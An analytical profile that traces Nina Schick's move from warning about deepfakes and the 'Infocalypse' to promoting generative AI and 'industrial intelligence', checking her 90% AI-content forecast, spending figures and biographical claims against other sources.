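# Nina Schick's shift from deepfake warnings to generative AI as an industrial revolution

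## How Schick moved from deepfakes to generative AI

Nina Schick is an author, speaker and adviser who works on how technology changes politics. She became known in 2020 for her book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, which warned that AI-made media would corrupt public information. By 2023 she was presenting the same technology as an engine for all creative and intellectual work, though she still repeated her earlier warnings as one part of this larger subject. Since 2025 she has spoken of "industrial intelligence", her name for AI as a source of economic and national power.

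A deepfake is AI-generated audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they never did. Deepfakes are one product of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code instead of only sorting existing data. In her early work, Schick mostly used the term "synthetic media" for anything that AI generates or alters, harmful or not. Information integrity is the degree to which people can rely on the origin and authenticity of what they read, see and hear. The "Infocalypse" of her title is the information environment she expects when that integrity fails, one so corrupted that people cannot agree on what is real.

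### From election work to the Infocalypse

Schick came to the subject from politics. In Wiblin and Harris's *#96* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that she had studied history, politics and languages in London and Cambridge, and that during the 2010s she had watched misleading images and clips spread during Russia's war in eastern Ukraine and the Brexit campaign. She pointed out that none of that material needed AI. In 2018 she was director of data and polling at Rasmussen Global, the consultancy of the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen. The consultancy helped to produce Dalia Research's *Democracy Perception Index 2018* (2018), a survey of how citizens see their own democracies. Commenting on the results, Schick said that democracies faced a "huge crisis of confidence amongst the electorate" as well as foreign interference (Common Dreams, 2018).

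Schick first saw deepfakes at the end of 2017. An anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" had used free research software to put the faces of famous women onto performers in pornographic films. Schick was struck that the women moved, laughed and changed expression, unlike in a doctored photograph. She was advising European politicians on Russian disinformation at the time, and she said in *Synthetic Media*, a CBS News *60 Minutes* report of October 2021, that from that point of view the technology was "a game-changer".

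In May 2018 Rasmussen and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, launched the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, which gave Schick a chance to show the technology to people with power. Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference Commission* (2018) listed former vice-president Joe Biden among the members and reported that Rasmussen Global had provided the first funding. Deepfakes were on the agenda early. In *Our elections are still not secure*, Rasmussen and Chertoff described working with a data firm on warnings that would flag suspect video. Schick recalled working with an AI company in 2018 to clone Donald Trump's voice for the leaders she was advising. It took many hours of recordings, and she said the result was not that good. In November 2018 the commission played a clip of this kind in Paris, in which an artificial Trump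 announced a nuclear strike on Russia; The Irish Times' *Election meddling to become more sophisticated, forum hears* opens with the text. Three years later, Schick noted, companies claimed to need only five seconds of audio to clone a voice.

Her 2020 book grew out of this work and argues that AI-generated content endangers individuals, companies and democracy. The internet, social media and smartphones already spread false material fast and far. People tend to believe what looks and sounds right, and they treat video almost as an extension of their own eyes. AI removes the cost and skill that had limited convincing fake video to film studios. Once people know that any video can be fake, someone caught on camera can dismiss a real one, an advantage that two academics had named the "liar's dividend". A society that cannot agree on any facts has no starting point for political debate. Schick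 calls this risk "existential", by which she means that liberal democracy might not survive it, not that humans might go extinct.

Schick worried less about people being fooled by fake videos than about real ones being dismissed as fake. The example she gave Wiblin and Harris was Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican candidate for the House of Representatives, who published a 23-page report in 2020 claiming that the video of George Floyd's death was a face-swap. Few people noticed, but Schick thought a similar claim from someone better known might be believed later in the decade. She was calmer about deepfakes themselves than her book's title suggests. She called media stories about fake nuclear announcements "hysterical", said that a really sophisticated video was still hard to make, and thought political liars didn't need one while their existing methods worked so well.

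Interviewers still mostly took the book as a warning. Faculty's *Deepfakes Q&A with Nina Schick part 1* (2021) introduced it by citing its "alarming examples". In the first part of Politicology's *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse with Nina Schick*, an undated two-part interview, host Ron Steslow discussed the Infocalypse, the limits of detection software and non-consensual pornography with her.

### What she was saying in 2022

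Schick's vocabulary had begun to change a little before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In July, *The wondrous world of Synthetic Media and Deepfakes at ADE Pro* (2022), from the music-industry conference Amsterdam Dance Event, announced a panel with her for October. It introduced her as a "cybersecurity expert" and the author of *Deepfakes*, though the panel was called "The Opportunities of Synthetic Media". In November she addressed the annual conference of Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, and Communicate magazine's *CIPR CONF 2022* (2022) called her a "generative AI expert" and a director of Tamang Ventures, her advisory firm. The magazine published its report on the day of ChatGPT's release, but she had already given the talk, so the chatbot cannot have prompted it. The audience's mood still matched her earlier warnings. Her forecast that AI would soon generate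 90% of online content drew gasps, which the reporter put down to despair.

The change of label came only weeks before ChatGPT, and Schick's newsletter and podcast, "The Era of Generative AI", seem to have started a few weeks after it. Upcarta's *The Era of Generative AI* preserves a post of 27 December 2022 recommending an episode, apparently the first, in which Schick talked to Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI. By the end of January, Write About Now (2023), a podcast for writers, was calling the newsletter a must-read and asking her how writers could survive.

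### Her own account of the change

Schick explained this shift at length in mid-2023. Her essay *Faking it* appeared in the journal of the RSA, a British society for social and practical reform. In a section headed "From deepfakes to generative AI", she traces her interest to 2017 and says that the ability to clone a person was only ever part of the change, because AI would come to "power the production of all information". In *Generative artificial intelligence is going to change what it means to be human*, an interview with Astorga for the consultancy Opinno, Schick said that her background in information warfare had led her to approach the technology "from the risk perspective", but that over the years she had "kind of pivoted" to working with start-ups that were building it. Through them she came to see misinformation as only one of the technology's effects. Her conversation that July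 for Sam Harris' *AI & Information Integrity* (2023) covers her earlier themes of fake video and authentication, but also generative design, productivity and the labour market.

The argument that joins the two subjects goes roughly like this:

1. Until the mid-2010s, AI was good at putting data into categories. In 2014 the researcher Ian Goodfellow set two neural networks against each other, one producing images and the other looking for faults in them, and the contest yielded convincing new images.
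2. The public met this ability through deepfakes, which Schick calls "the first viral form of generative AI".
3. Nothing ties the ability to faces. Machines can learn to produce any kind of data that people store digitally, including text, computer code and the structures of proteins.
4. Most of what people make with their minds now exists in digital form. A machine that creates such data can therefore assist in law, accountancy, programming or drug discovery, and fakery is one use among very many.

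The second step is historically accurate, and it explains why someone who studied disinformation encountered the technology years before most business writers did. The third step is more accurate about what the systems do than about how they work. Goodfellow's competing networks and ChatGPT both generate data, but ChatGPT uses a different method, predicting the next piece of a text, and progress in one did not guarantee progress in the other.

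The argument depends most on its fourth step, which deepfakes support least. A deepfake only has to look real, so machines might make good ones long before they can write an accurate legal brief or propose an enzyme that works. Schick's readers in 2023 therefore needed separate evidence that generated work was accurate enough to use, and her examples from medicine and climate research were a start. The narrower conclusion, that the subject is larger than fakery, requires only that the same tools have some large honest uses, and by 2023 they plainly did.

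### Conversion or widening?

Schick's statements in 2020 and 2021 make it hard to call her move to generative AI a conversion, though her audiences may well have experienced it as one. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, she told an online conference of marketers that synthetic media would make visual production cheaper, faster and easier for everyone. Her examples, according to the marketing-information company WARC, were a model who licenses her image and stays in bed, a chief executive who addresses staff in many languages after a few clicks, and an insurer's advertisement built on an altered old sports broadcast. She turned to the dangers only after that, calling the technology the most sophisticated tool of disinformation yet. That December she joined a panel on both the promise and the dangers of synthetic media, though the page for it on her own site is headed *The Dangers of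 Deepfakes* (2020).

The best single piece of evidence of this shift is Schick's interview with Wiblin and Harris, published in April 2021. Asked what she was working on, she said she had started with deepfakes and disinformation and had "very quickly realized that it's actually much more profound than that", and she spoke of a change in the whole future of human creation. She praised Synthesia, a London company that turns typed text into videos of speaking avatars, and VocaliD, which builds voices for people who have lost their own. That October, she told CBS News that the technology was "neutral", compared it to the birth of the internet, and saw a "very compelling case" for commercial use. She had therefore made most of her 2023 argument by late 2021.

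The good uses Schick named in 2020 and 2021 were nearly all ways of making media, such as films, advertisements, training videos and voices. She knew about GPT-3, the OpenAI text model that preceded ChatGPT, but she discussed it with Wiblin as a tool of persuasion and cited research on whether it could radicalise people. She also ranked text below video, because most people now go to video first. The technology's public breakthrough then came through text. Her view therefore probably widened twice. By 2020 she had moved from deception to media production in general, based on her own reading of the field. The step from media to all knowledge work appears only in 2022 and 2023, and events did much to prompt it.

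Later descriptions make this shift less visible. In the RSA essay, Schick writes that she has studied generative AI's effect on humanity "for the past decade", but later says she first encountered AI-generated content in 2017, six years before the essay. Descriptions of her 2020 book have also changed. CBS News introduced it in 2021 as one of the first books on deepfakes, while Raise The Bar's *Nina Schick*, a speaker agency's profile, calls it the world's first generative AI book. A talk she gave on the book has been redescribed in a similar way. Intelligence Squared's *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse with Nina Schick and Carl Miller* (2020) advertised a "real threat for democracy". On her own site, *Deepfakes expert Nina Schick with Intelligence Squared* (Schick, 2023) first presents synthetic media as a revolutionary development with legitimate applications, then turns to the threat. The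 talk did cover non-malicious uses, so the newer summary is fair, but it makes Schick look more like a generative AI analyst than she would have seemed to listeners in 2020.

### Commercial interests

Schick's pivot to start-ups also changed how she earned her living. In May 2023 Worldwide Speakers Group's *Nina Schick* (2023) described her as the founder of Tamang Ventures and an adviser to Synthesia and to Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating media. According to Executive Speakers Bureau's *Nina Schick*, she is also a founding member of the AI Council of Qlik, a data-analytics company, and holds "active advisory and equity roles" with the three firms. This suggests that she gains if at least some of them grow in value, though the bureau does not specify which ones she has shares in. The bureau lists a fee of $50,000 to $100,000 for a speech in person, and Speakers Inc's *Nina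 Schick* lists $100,000 to $250,000. These are asking prices, and clients may pay less.

She therefore has a financial reason to think well of generative AI. It is less clear that money explains the direction of her shift, because she advises both Synthesia, which benefits if companies welcome synthetic video, and Truepic, which benefits if they fear it. Her work for Truepic gave her a strong commercial reason to keep warning about the Infocalypse. In April 2023 Schick appeared in a deepfake of herself, made by the studio Revel.ai and carrying a Truepic mark that identified it as artificial. *Deepfake Video Showcases Authenticating Watermark and Warns Against Synthetic Media’s Disinformation Power* (2023) describes the film, which was both a warning and a product demonstration.

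Timing does not settle the matter either, because Schick's biographies do not say when she began advising Synthesia. She praised the company publicly in 2021, two years before Worldwide Speakers Group listed her as an adviser to it. If she took the role after praising the company, the work followed from her good opinion, but if she already held it, the praise was partly promotion.

Her own explanation deserves some credit. People who work with the builders of a technology learn things about it that its critics miss, and what she says she learned agrees with views she had been expressing since 2020. But this work also surrounds advisers with founders who believe in their products, which can shift their judgement without any dishonesty. A reader can believe she is sincere and still want her to disclose her interests wherever they bear on her advice, which she has done unevenly. With Astorga,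 she recommended cryptographic labels of origin and mentioned that a company she advised used them, but didn't name it. In the RSA essay, she called authentication one of the most promising remedies. The author's note described her as an "author, entrepreneur and advisor specialising in generative AI" who had earlier advised leaders on geopolitical crises, but it named none of the companies she worked with.

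### The claim about President Biden

Many of her biographies say that she has advised or briefed Joe Biden. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, writes that she has advised "Joe Biden, the President of the United States", and *Nina Schick*, a profile on Qlik's website, uses almost the same words. Raise The Bar calls her "Advisor to President Joe Biden". Executive Speakers Bureau says she "briefed" him, and her own website says that she has "advised and worked with" leaders including him.

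Schick's own accounts are more modest. In the RSA essay she dates the work to 2017 and notes that Biden was then a former vice-president. She told Wiblin and Harris that in 2018 she was advising a group of leaders that included Biden and Rasmussen. That fits the Transatlantic Commission, which launched in May 2018, so the essay's date is either slightly early or refers to the preparations. Neither account describes her advising Biden after he became president in January 2021. Most likely, she did real work for a body on which he sat, and the biographies described him by his later title.

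Two other leaders are described in a similar way. Executive Speakers Bureau says Schick advised "the Secretary General of NATO", but Rasmussen left NATO in 2014. SAG-AFTRA lists Emmanuel Macron, "President of France", among the leaders she has advised, while the bureau describes work on his 2017 campaign, before he held the office. Agencies write such copy to sell speeches, and Schick may not have written all of it, though the line about President Biden also appears on her own site. These discrepancies don't affect her arguments about technology, but they do affect how much weight to give her standing as an insider, which her current publicity uses to support what she says about AI and state power.

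## Generative AI as an engine for knowledge work, and the 90% forecast

In 2023 and 2024, Schick's main economic claim was that generative AI would change nearly all knowledge work. In her mid-2023 interview with Astorga, she called the technology "almost a combustion engine" for creating everything that people had assumed was unique to human creativity and intelligence. That year she also made her best-known forecast, that AI might generate 90% of online content by 2025, though her claim about knowledge work could hold even if the forecast was wrong.

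### The combustion-engine argument

Put in order, her answers to Astorga run like this:

1. Generative AI can help with skilled work of many kinds, from law, accountancy and coding to drug discovery and personalised visual entertainment.
2. By 2023 the technology was mature enough for companies to use in this work.
3. Big technology companies had made it central to their strategy and were building it into software that people already had. Her example was Microsoft, whose products hundreds of millions of people use.
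4. Generative AI will therefore be one of the most profound technological revolutions in history, and it will unfold very quickly.

Schick's claim that generative AI is an engine for knowledge work is much larger than her earlier claim that AI makes media cheaper to produce, and harder to prove. The earlier claim concerns one group of industries, and a viewer can judge the product by looking at it. An engine can drive a pump, a lorry or a boat, and most of its value arises in industries that don't make engines. If AI works the same way, the gains should appear in places like law firms and laboratories, as hours saved or drugs found.

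The prediction about speed depends on the third step, which is right about access. Microsoft can give an accountant a drafting assistant with one software update, whereas a factory owner had to buy an engine and install it. But the accountant's firm still has to decide which work to hand over, who checks it and who answers for the mistakes. Her examples also include chemists looking for new proteins, who need specialist models that don't come with office software.

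### How she told it to business audiences

Schick adapted the claim to her listeners. In January 2023, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, she told a film and television audience that AI would be a "foundational building block for all content creation", SAG-AFTRA reported. This was still the older claim about media, but she went further for corporate clients, saying in London Speaker Bureau's undated video *Interview with Nina Schick* that generative AI can speed up "every single workflow".

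In January 2024 she spoke to business event organisers. Wagner, in *Generative AI*, reported her saying that AI creations could now pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. That October she had a twenty-minute slot on the main stage at Celosphere, the conference of Celonis, whose software maps how work moves through a company. Celonis' *TED Talk by Nina Schick* advertised her insights on AI's "truly transformative power" and on how to lead in an age that AI dominates.

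The version in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (Poughia, 2025), written for the technology site Dataconomy, leaves out most of the caution. Schick calls generative AI an engine "for all human creative and intelligent activity" and says every industry will change. She compares the moment to 1993, when businesses were first told to prepare for the internet. She describes that as thirty years ago, so she may have given these answers in about 2023, well before they were published. The Digital Insider's *Nina Schick, author*, a repost of an interview with the trade site AI News, has nearly the same answers in slightly different words.

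In both interviews she advises companies to choose priority areas with long-term gains in mind and to set up a working group on generative AI. She says a business that forms such a group "will be transformed", but a working group alone is unlikely to achieve that. Her comparison with the internet is also hard to reconcile with her claim about speed, because many of the companies that rightly took the internet seriously in 1993 waited a decade or more before it changed their own industry.

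### Where the 90% figure came from

The forecast reached a wide public on 13 January 2023, when Schick told Yahoo Finance Live, "I think we might reach 90% of online content generated by AI by 2025," and added that the technology was "exponential". The write-up by Garfinkle (2023) was headlined *90% of online content could be ‘generated by AI by 2025’*, and other sites soon repeated the number. PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* also quoted her prediction that the tools shocking people at the start of 2023 would seem "quite quaint" by the end of the year. MacDailyNews published *90% of online content could be generated by Generative AI by 2025* and entered that headline into ChatGPT, which replied that a specific percentage by a specific date was difficult to predict.

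Schick had been using the 90% figure for some time, but the type of content it covered and the date attached to it had changed. In April 2021 she told Wiblin and Harris that some experts she had talked to expected AI to generate up to 90% of audiovisual content online by the end of the decade, which she called a "punchy stat". In an undated article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, she again cited "some experts", this time for a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online video within five to seven years, and acknowledged that this might be ambitious. According to SAG-AFTRA's profile of her, her 2020 book predicted that AI would generate over 90% of all online content by 2030. By November 2022 she was telling the public-relations conference that 2026 was more accurate than 2030. Within two months she had moved the date to 2025.

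Between the podcast and the Yahoo interview, Schick moved the deadline about five years closer, widened the forecast from audiovisual material to everything online, and presented as her own a figure she had earlier credited to experts. None of these versions includes a calculation. Calling the change "exponential" doesn't replace one, because a tool can improve very fast while the share of people who publish with it levels off.

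*Facing reality?*, a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributes to "experts" an estimate that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Its footnote for the figure cites only Schick's 2020 book, with no page number. The year 2026 fits the "five to seven years" of her ICAEW article better than the 2030 in her profile, but either way the figure traces back to her and the experts she didn't name in the podcast or the article. Communicate magazine told its readers that Europol's report supported her prediction, but that support was circular because the only source it cited for the figure was her book.

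People who sold the technology were making similar forecasts. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He runs Synthesia, the video company Schick advises. Schick talked to founders like him, who had commercial reasons to expect a large amount of AI video, though nothing shows that she took her figure from him. Riparbelli now says the share is hard to measure and the web will approach 95% in the coming years.

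### One hundred articles, counted both ways

When Astorga asked about the forecast, Schick explained it more loosely than most readers of the headlines would have guessed. She meant the 90% to express her view that this was the last era in which most of what people see online "doesn't have some layer of AI creation to it". She counted Instagram and TikTok filters as early examples of this layer.

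The difference between a layer of AI and content made wholly by AI is large. Take 100 imaginary articles:

| How the article came about | Number |
|---|---|
| AI wrote all of it | 40 |
| AI drafted it and a person edited it, leaving most of the AI text in place | 10 |
| A person wrote it, and AI corrected the language or made the picture | 40 |
| Nobody used AI at any point | 10 |

The AI-generated share of the same 100 articles depends on the counting rule. It is 40% if only articles made wholly by AI count, 50% if articles whose text is mostly from AI count, and 90% if every article with a layer of AI counts.

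Real counts also depend on how much AI text a piece must contain to qualify. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) relays an analysis by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers. An AI detector labelled 10 columns (3%) as at least 80% AI and found some AI text in another 40, which brings the share with any AI text to 16%.

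Schick was already using the looser meaning before the forecast became famous. In a February 2021 interview with Schaefer (2021), published in *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, she expected all content to be "either wholly or partially generated by AI" within five to seven years. On 5 January 2023, she joined a SAG-AFTRA panel on Hollywood at CES. RightsTech's *CES* (2023) reports that she projected there that 90% of content may be AI-generated "at least in part" by 2025. Eight days later, the sentence on Yahoo that made the forecast famous omitted that qualification. The London Speaker Bureau's version also omits the word "might".

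### What the counts of web text show

Graphite, a digital marketing agency, published the first large test in October 2025, and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* compared the result with Europol's figure. Graphite had drawn 65,000 web addresses at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, though its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* now gives the number as 43,000. The sample included only English-language articles and listicles of at least 100 words, published between January 2020 and May 2025. Graphite ran each one through a detector called Surfer in 500-word chunks and counted it as AI-generated if Surfer classified more than half of the content that way. By that measure, AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly equal.

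Detectors make mistakes, so Graphite measured Surfer's. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If those rates hold for the whole sample, a measured share of 50% means a true share of about 48%:

(0.50 − 0.042) ÷ (0.994 − 0.042) ≈ 0.48

If the true share had been 90%, Surfer would have missed about 45% of all AI articles. Articles written by other models may be harder to detect than GPT-4o's, but probably not by that much.

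The update, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers 55,400 URLs up to March 2026 and averages the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of older articles. Mostly AI-written articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then leveled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last, and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite guesses that publishers found such articles did badly in search. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) interpreted the plateau as a sign that machines had not taken over online writing so far.

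Graphite counts new articles, but most of the web is older. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors, which Pew did not do. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The difference between 10% and 24% shows how uncertain these counts are. The second paper also found that growth had sped up to 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Even at that pace, the web would not reach 90% until about 2034.

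For written content, the 90% forecast was wrong if it meant content made wholly or mostly by AI. In 2025, the AI-made share of new articles was about 40 percentage points below the forecast, and the share for the web as a whole was much lower still. Her milder remark on Yahoo, that AI would start to produce the majority of digital content, was nearly right for new articles. None of these studies covered video or images, which her 90% figure first referred to.

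The looser reading is harder to test. Graphite did not check how well its detectors handle an AI draft that a person has rewritten, and no text detector can show that a writer used AI for research or images. Researchers told Axios that today's tools and definitions don't allow a definitive count. Perhaps 90% of new content did have some layer of AI by the end of 2025, but the share of everything online, old pages included, was almost certainly lower. If more than a third of the newer pages in Pew's sample show signs of AI but only a tenth of all the pages do, the newer pages must be less than a third of the sample, and the rest went up before ChatGPT existed.

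The looser forecast is also less useful to a business. If a filter on a holiday photo counts, the threshold is so low that passing it reveals little about how much work AI has taken on. Supporting the engine argument takes other evidence anyway, because companies rarely publish their contracts, audits and internal code. AI could change all of that work while people still wrote half of the new articles on the web.

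### The next trillion-dollar company

In the London Speaker Bureau interview, Schick also said she had "no doubt" that the next trillion-dollar company would be "in the generative AI space". The interviewer calls ChatGPT "the new trendy word", which suggests the interview took place in early 2023. If so, the next company to reach that value was Nvidia, whose market value first passed $1 trillion in May 2023 as demand grew for its chips, which other companies use to train and run generative models.

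That makes her right only if a chipmaker counts as part of the generative AI space. She may well have meant the companies that build the models, since on Yahoo she had predicted higher valuations for OpenAI and a wave of new generative AI companies. If so, she was wrong about the kind of company but right about which technology would drive valuations up. A trillion-dollar valuation for OpenAI or one of its rivals at the end of 2026 would support her general view of the industry, but it wouldn't change this result, because Nvidia reached that value first.

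## Industrial intelligence: AI as infrastructure and national power

Industrial intelligence is Schick's name for machine intelligence that companies produce at scale, with chips, data centres and energy, and supply as a utility. She also calls it "the industrialization of intelligence". She was using that phrase by 30 April 2025, when the product-testing company UL Solutions held the webinar *The Industrialization of Intelligence with Nina Schick* (2025). The webinar covered sensors, predictive maintenance and cutting waste, and had little to do with national power. At the Qlik Connect conference the same year, she told TechInformed (2025) that AI was about "the redistribution of global power".

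Her newsletter changed too. The directory page Reletter's *Industrial Intelligence* lists it under the new name, with "The Era of Generative AI" surviving only in the page's address. The posts listed there cover technology protectionism, control of the "full stack" and Nvidia's earnings as a "geopolitical barometer". (That last post gives Nvidia's $44.1 billion for the quarter as profit. It was revenue.)

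When Schick compared generative AI to a combustion engine in 2023, she was mostly interested in what people would do with it. Now she is at least as interested in who owns the infrastructure that produces it. An earlier biography on her site describes AI as "a physical, geopolitical, and industrial transformation" as well as a software revolution. The abstract for an undated keynote, Aurora Live's *In conversation with Nina Schick*, goes further, stating that AI "is not a software revolution" but an industrial one, and that companies should ask whether they produce intelligence, consume it or depend on it.

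The new claim doesn't follow from the old one. AI could transform every law firm and laboratory while the models became a cheap commodity, in which case owning data centres would give a country little power over others.

### How the argument works

Schick's fullest statement of the thesis is a podcast interview with Geoff Nielson, Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI World Order*, which StationLM's *AI, Power, and the New Global Order with Nina Schick* (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. She begins with scaling laws. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes noticed that errors fall along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow, so that small models give a fair idea of how a much larger one will do. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured how badly a model predicts the next piece of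 a text, and found that this error falls with compute, C, roughly as follows:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts prediction error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. The bills grow so fast because each further 11% cut needs ten times as much compute as the one before. But a scaling law is an observed pattern that could stop holding, and it covers only prediction error, so it can't be used to tell whether the next model will be able to do an accountant's job.

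Schick then says, correctly, that inference, the running of a trained model, is getting cheaper as engineers get more out of each chip and each watt. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes the journalist Carl Franzen on DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at about a sixth of their price. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens (a token is roughly a short word). The price of a given level of ability is clearly falling fast. But the newest and most demanding systems still need a lot of computing power, and in October 2026 Meta told investors that its Muse product was still "very compute-intensive to run".

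Schick argues that cheap intelligence that everyone wants becomes a utility, available around the clock like electricity. It therefore needs an industrial base of chips, data centres and power stations, and she thinks running the models will take more of this capacity than training them. In her view, whoever owns this base gains wealth, because everybody else "has to build on top of this infrastructure", and hard power, because defence systems run on compute. Her example is Donald Trump travelling abroad with American technology executives to sell "the full stack" to governments in the Gulf and elsewhere.

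Schick makes the step from infrastructure to wealth sound easier than it is. She expects the price of intelligence to fall almost to zero and its infrastructure to become the most valuable in the world. Both can happen if people use vastly more intelligence or if something in the supply chain stays scarce, but she doesn't say which she expects. Supplying something indispensable also doesn't necessarily bring political power, since few people think of their electricity company as a ruler.

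Another problem is that Amazon and Google own the data centres, not the American government. Schick herself says these companies are more powerful than nation states, which is hard to reconcile with counting them as an American asset. The government does have some power over them, mainly through law and export controls, and her argument would be stronger if she included this.

### Her figures

Schick told Nielson that the largest cloud companies had spent over $500 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and would spend over $600 billion in 2026. The counts for 2025 are all lower than hers. They come from Bloomberg, for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, 2026); the Financial Times (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026); and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*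 (2026), which adds up the companies' own reports. The latest totals for 2026 are in the October edition of *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also counts SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's xAI.

| Count | Companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick, January 2026 | "Hyperscalers" | over $500bn | over $600bn |
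| Axios | Four | $359bn | about $650bn |
| Tom's Hardware | Four | $410bn | $725bn |
| Platformonomics and Fitzgerald | Four | $416bn | $720–740bn |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Four and SpaceX | not given | up to $828bn |

Including the software company Oracle doesn't make the figure for 2025 accurate. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) gives a forecast for five companies that implies they spent about $440 billion in 2025. The forecast may also be the source of her 2026 number, or at least a sign that the number was circulating.

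Her 2026 forecast was too low for total spending, but she said the money was going "just" on AI infrastructure, and the same article put AI's share at roughly 75%. If that share held, the four companies would spend about $550 billion on AI in 2026, slightly less than she forecast, and including SpaceX would bring the total slightly above her figure. These budgets are also worldwide, while she presented the 2025 figure as spending in the United States. Still, the scale of her forecast was right, and spending has grown faster than she expected.

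Her claim that American companies own 80% of Europe's computing infrastructure is harder to verify. The closest reliable figure is Synergy Research Group's 2025 estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market. That estimate measures revenue and excludes the computers that companies and governments run for themselves. She may have been thinking of a figure politicians in Brussels often cite, that the EU depends on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Both figures show that Europe depends on foreign technology.

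In O'Reilly's *Nina Schick: "This is the first AI war"* (2026), a New Statesman interview from March 2026, she said that Taiwan still makes 92% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. That figure dates from 2019. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group published it in 2021 as Taiwan's share of manufacturing capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, a measure of how finely a factory can make them. Their 2024 update put the share at 69% in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. Taiwan's lead is larger in the newest chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI, so the vulnerability she describes remains.

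### AGI and the Industrial Revolution

Schick also told Nielson that this is "potentially the most consequential moment in human history", because people are in the "foothills" of creating a general intelligence that isn't biological. AGI usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Schick sets the bar at better than human, and expects it "maybe" within our lifetime or, later in the same interview, in the coming decades. That timetable is cautious for such a large claim, and several people who run AI laboratories speak of only a few years.

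Schick's argument about industrial intelligence could hold even if she is wrong about AGI, since ordinary models that draft contracts and write code also need data centres. It could also fail even if AGI arrives, because AGI might make its owners no richer than their competitors.

Schick's precedent is the Industrial Revolution. She says China and India accounted for most of the world's output before it, and the West then grew rich and powerful because it had better technology. Her first claim is nearly right, since the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the two countries produced about half of world output between 1500 and 1820, and under a tenth by 1950. But in 1820 they also had more than half of the world's people. When nearly everyone farmed by hand, a country's share of output mostly reflected its population, so the earlier Asian lead is poor evidence that whoever owns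 the best technology becomes richest.

The fall that followed is better evidence. Machines let British workers produce far more than Indian or Chinese workers, and steam gunboats helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War. A similar shift in power is plausible if AI raises output per person in some countries as much as steam and steel did, and other countries can't catch up quickly.

The analogy is weaker on ownership. Britain industrialised first, but by 1900 the United States and Germany had overtaken it in steel. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across their whole economy, more than by dominating the industry that makes it. Schwartz (2025), in *Will America Ride the Next Wave of Innovation and Growth?*, also argues that company organisation, law and geopolitics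 help determine whether a country gets the full benefit of a technology.

A steam engine also had to be where the work was, but people in Kathmandu can use a model running in Texas. Nepal owned almost none of the internet's infrastructure, yet Schick, who grew up there, told Nielson that the internet transformed the country's economy and culture within a generation.

### Building models and deploying them

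Schick separates the contest to build the best models from the contest to put them to use across a society, and she expects America to win the first. In January 2026 she bet that the year's biggest advances would come from Google and xAI (the official transcript has "Z"), and she doubted that OpenAI could last without its own infrastructure. She was half right, since Google is among the leaders at the end of 2026 but xAI is not. Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the leaders, although they rent most of their computing power. In March, S&P Global (2026) already described the model market as largely dominated by those two companies. SpaceX's budget of up to $88 billion hasn't changed that yet.

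She looks to China for the second contest. She thinks a shortage of compute will keep Chinese laboratories behind at the frontier, but she also thinks the country has a sense of mission and a government that pushes adoption. She points out that China's leaders paid attention when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and that a year later they published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. She told O'Reilly that China's new five-year plan aims for about 90% deployment in key industries by 2030. In August 2025, the State Council had set a 90% target for the use of smart devices and AI agents, which is easier to reach than deploying AI across 90% of an industry's work.

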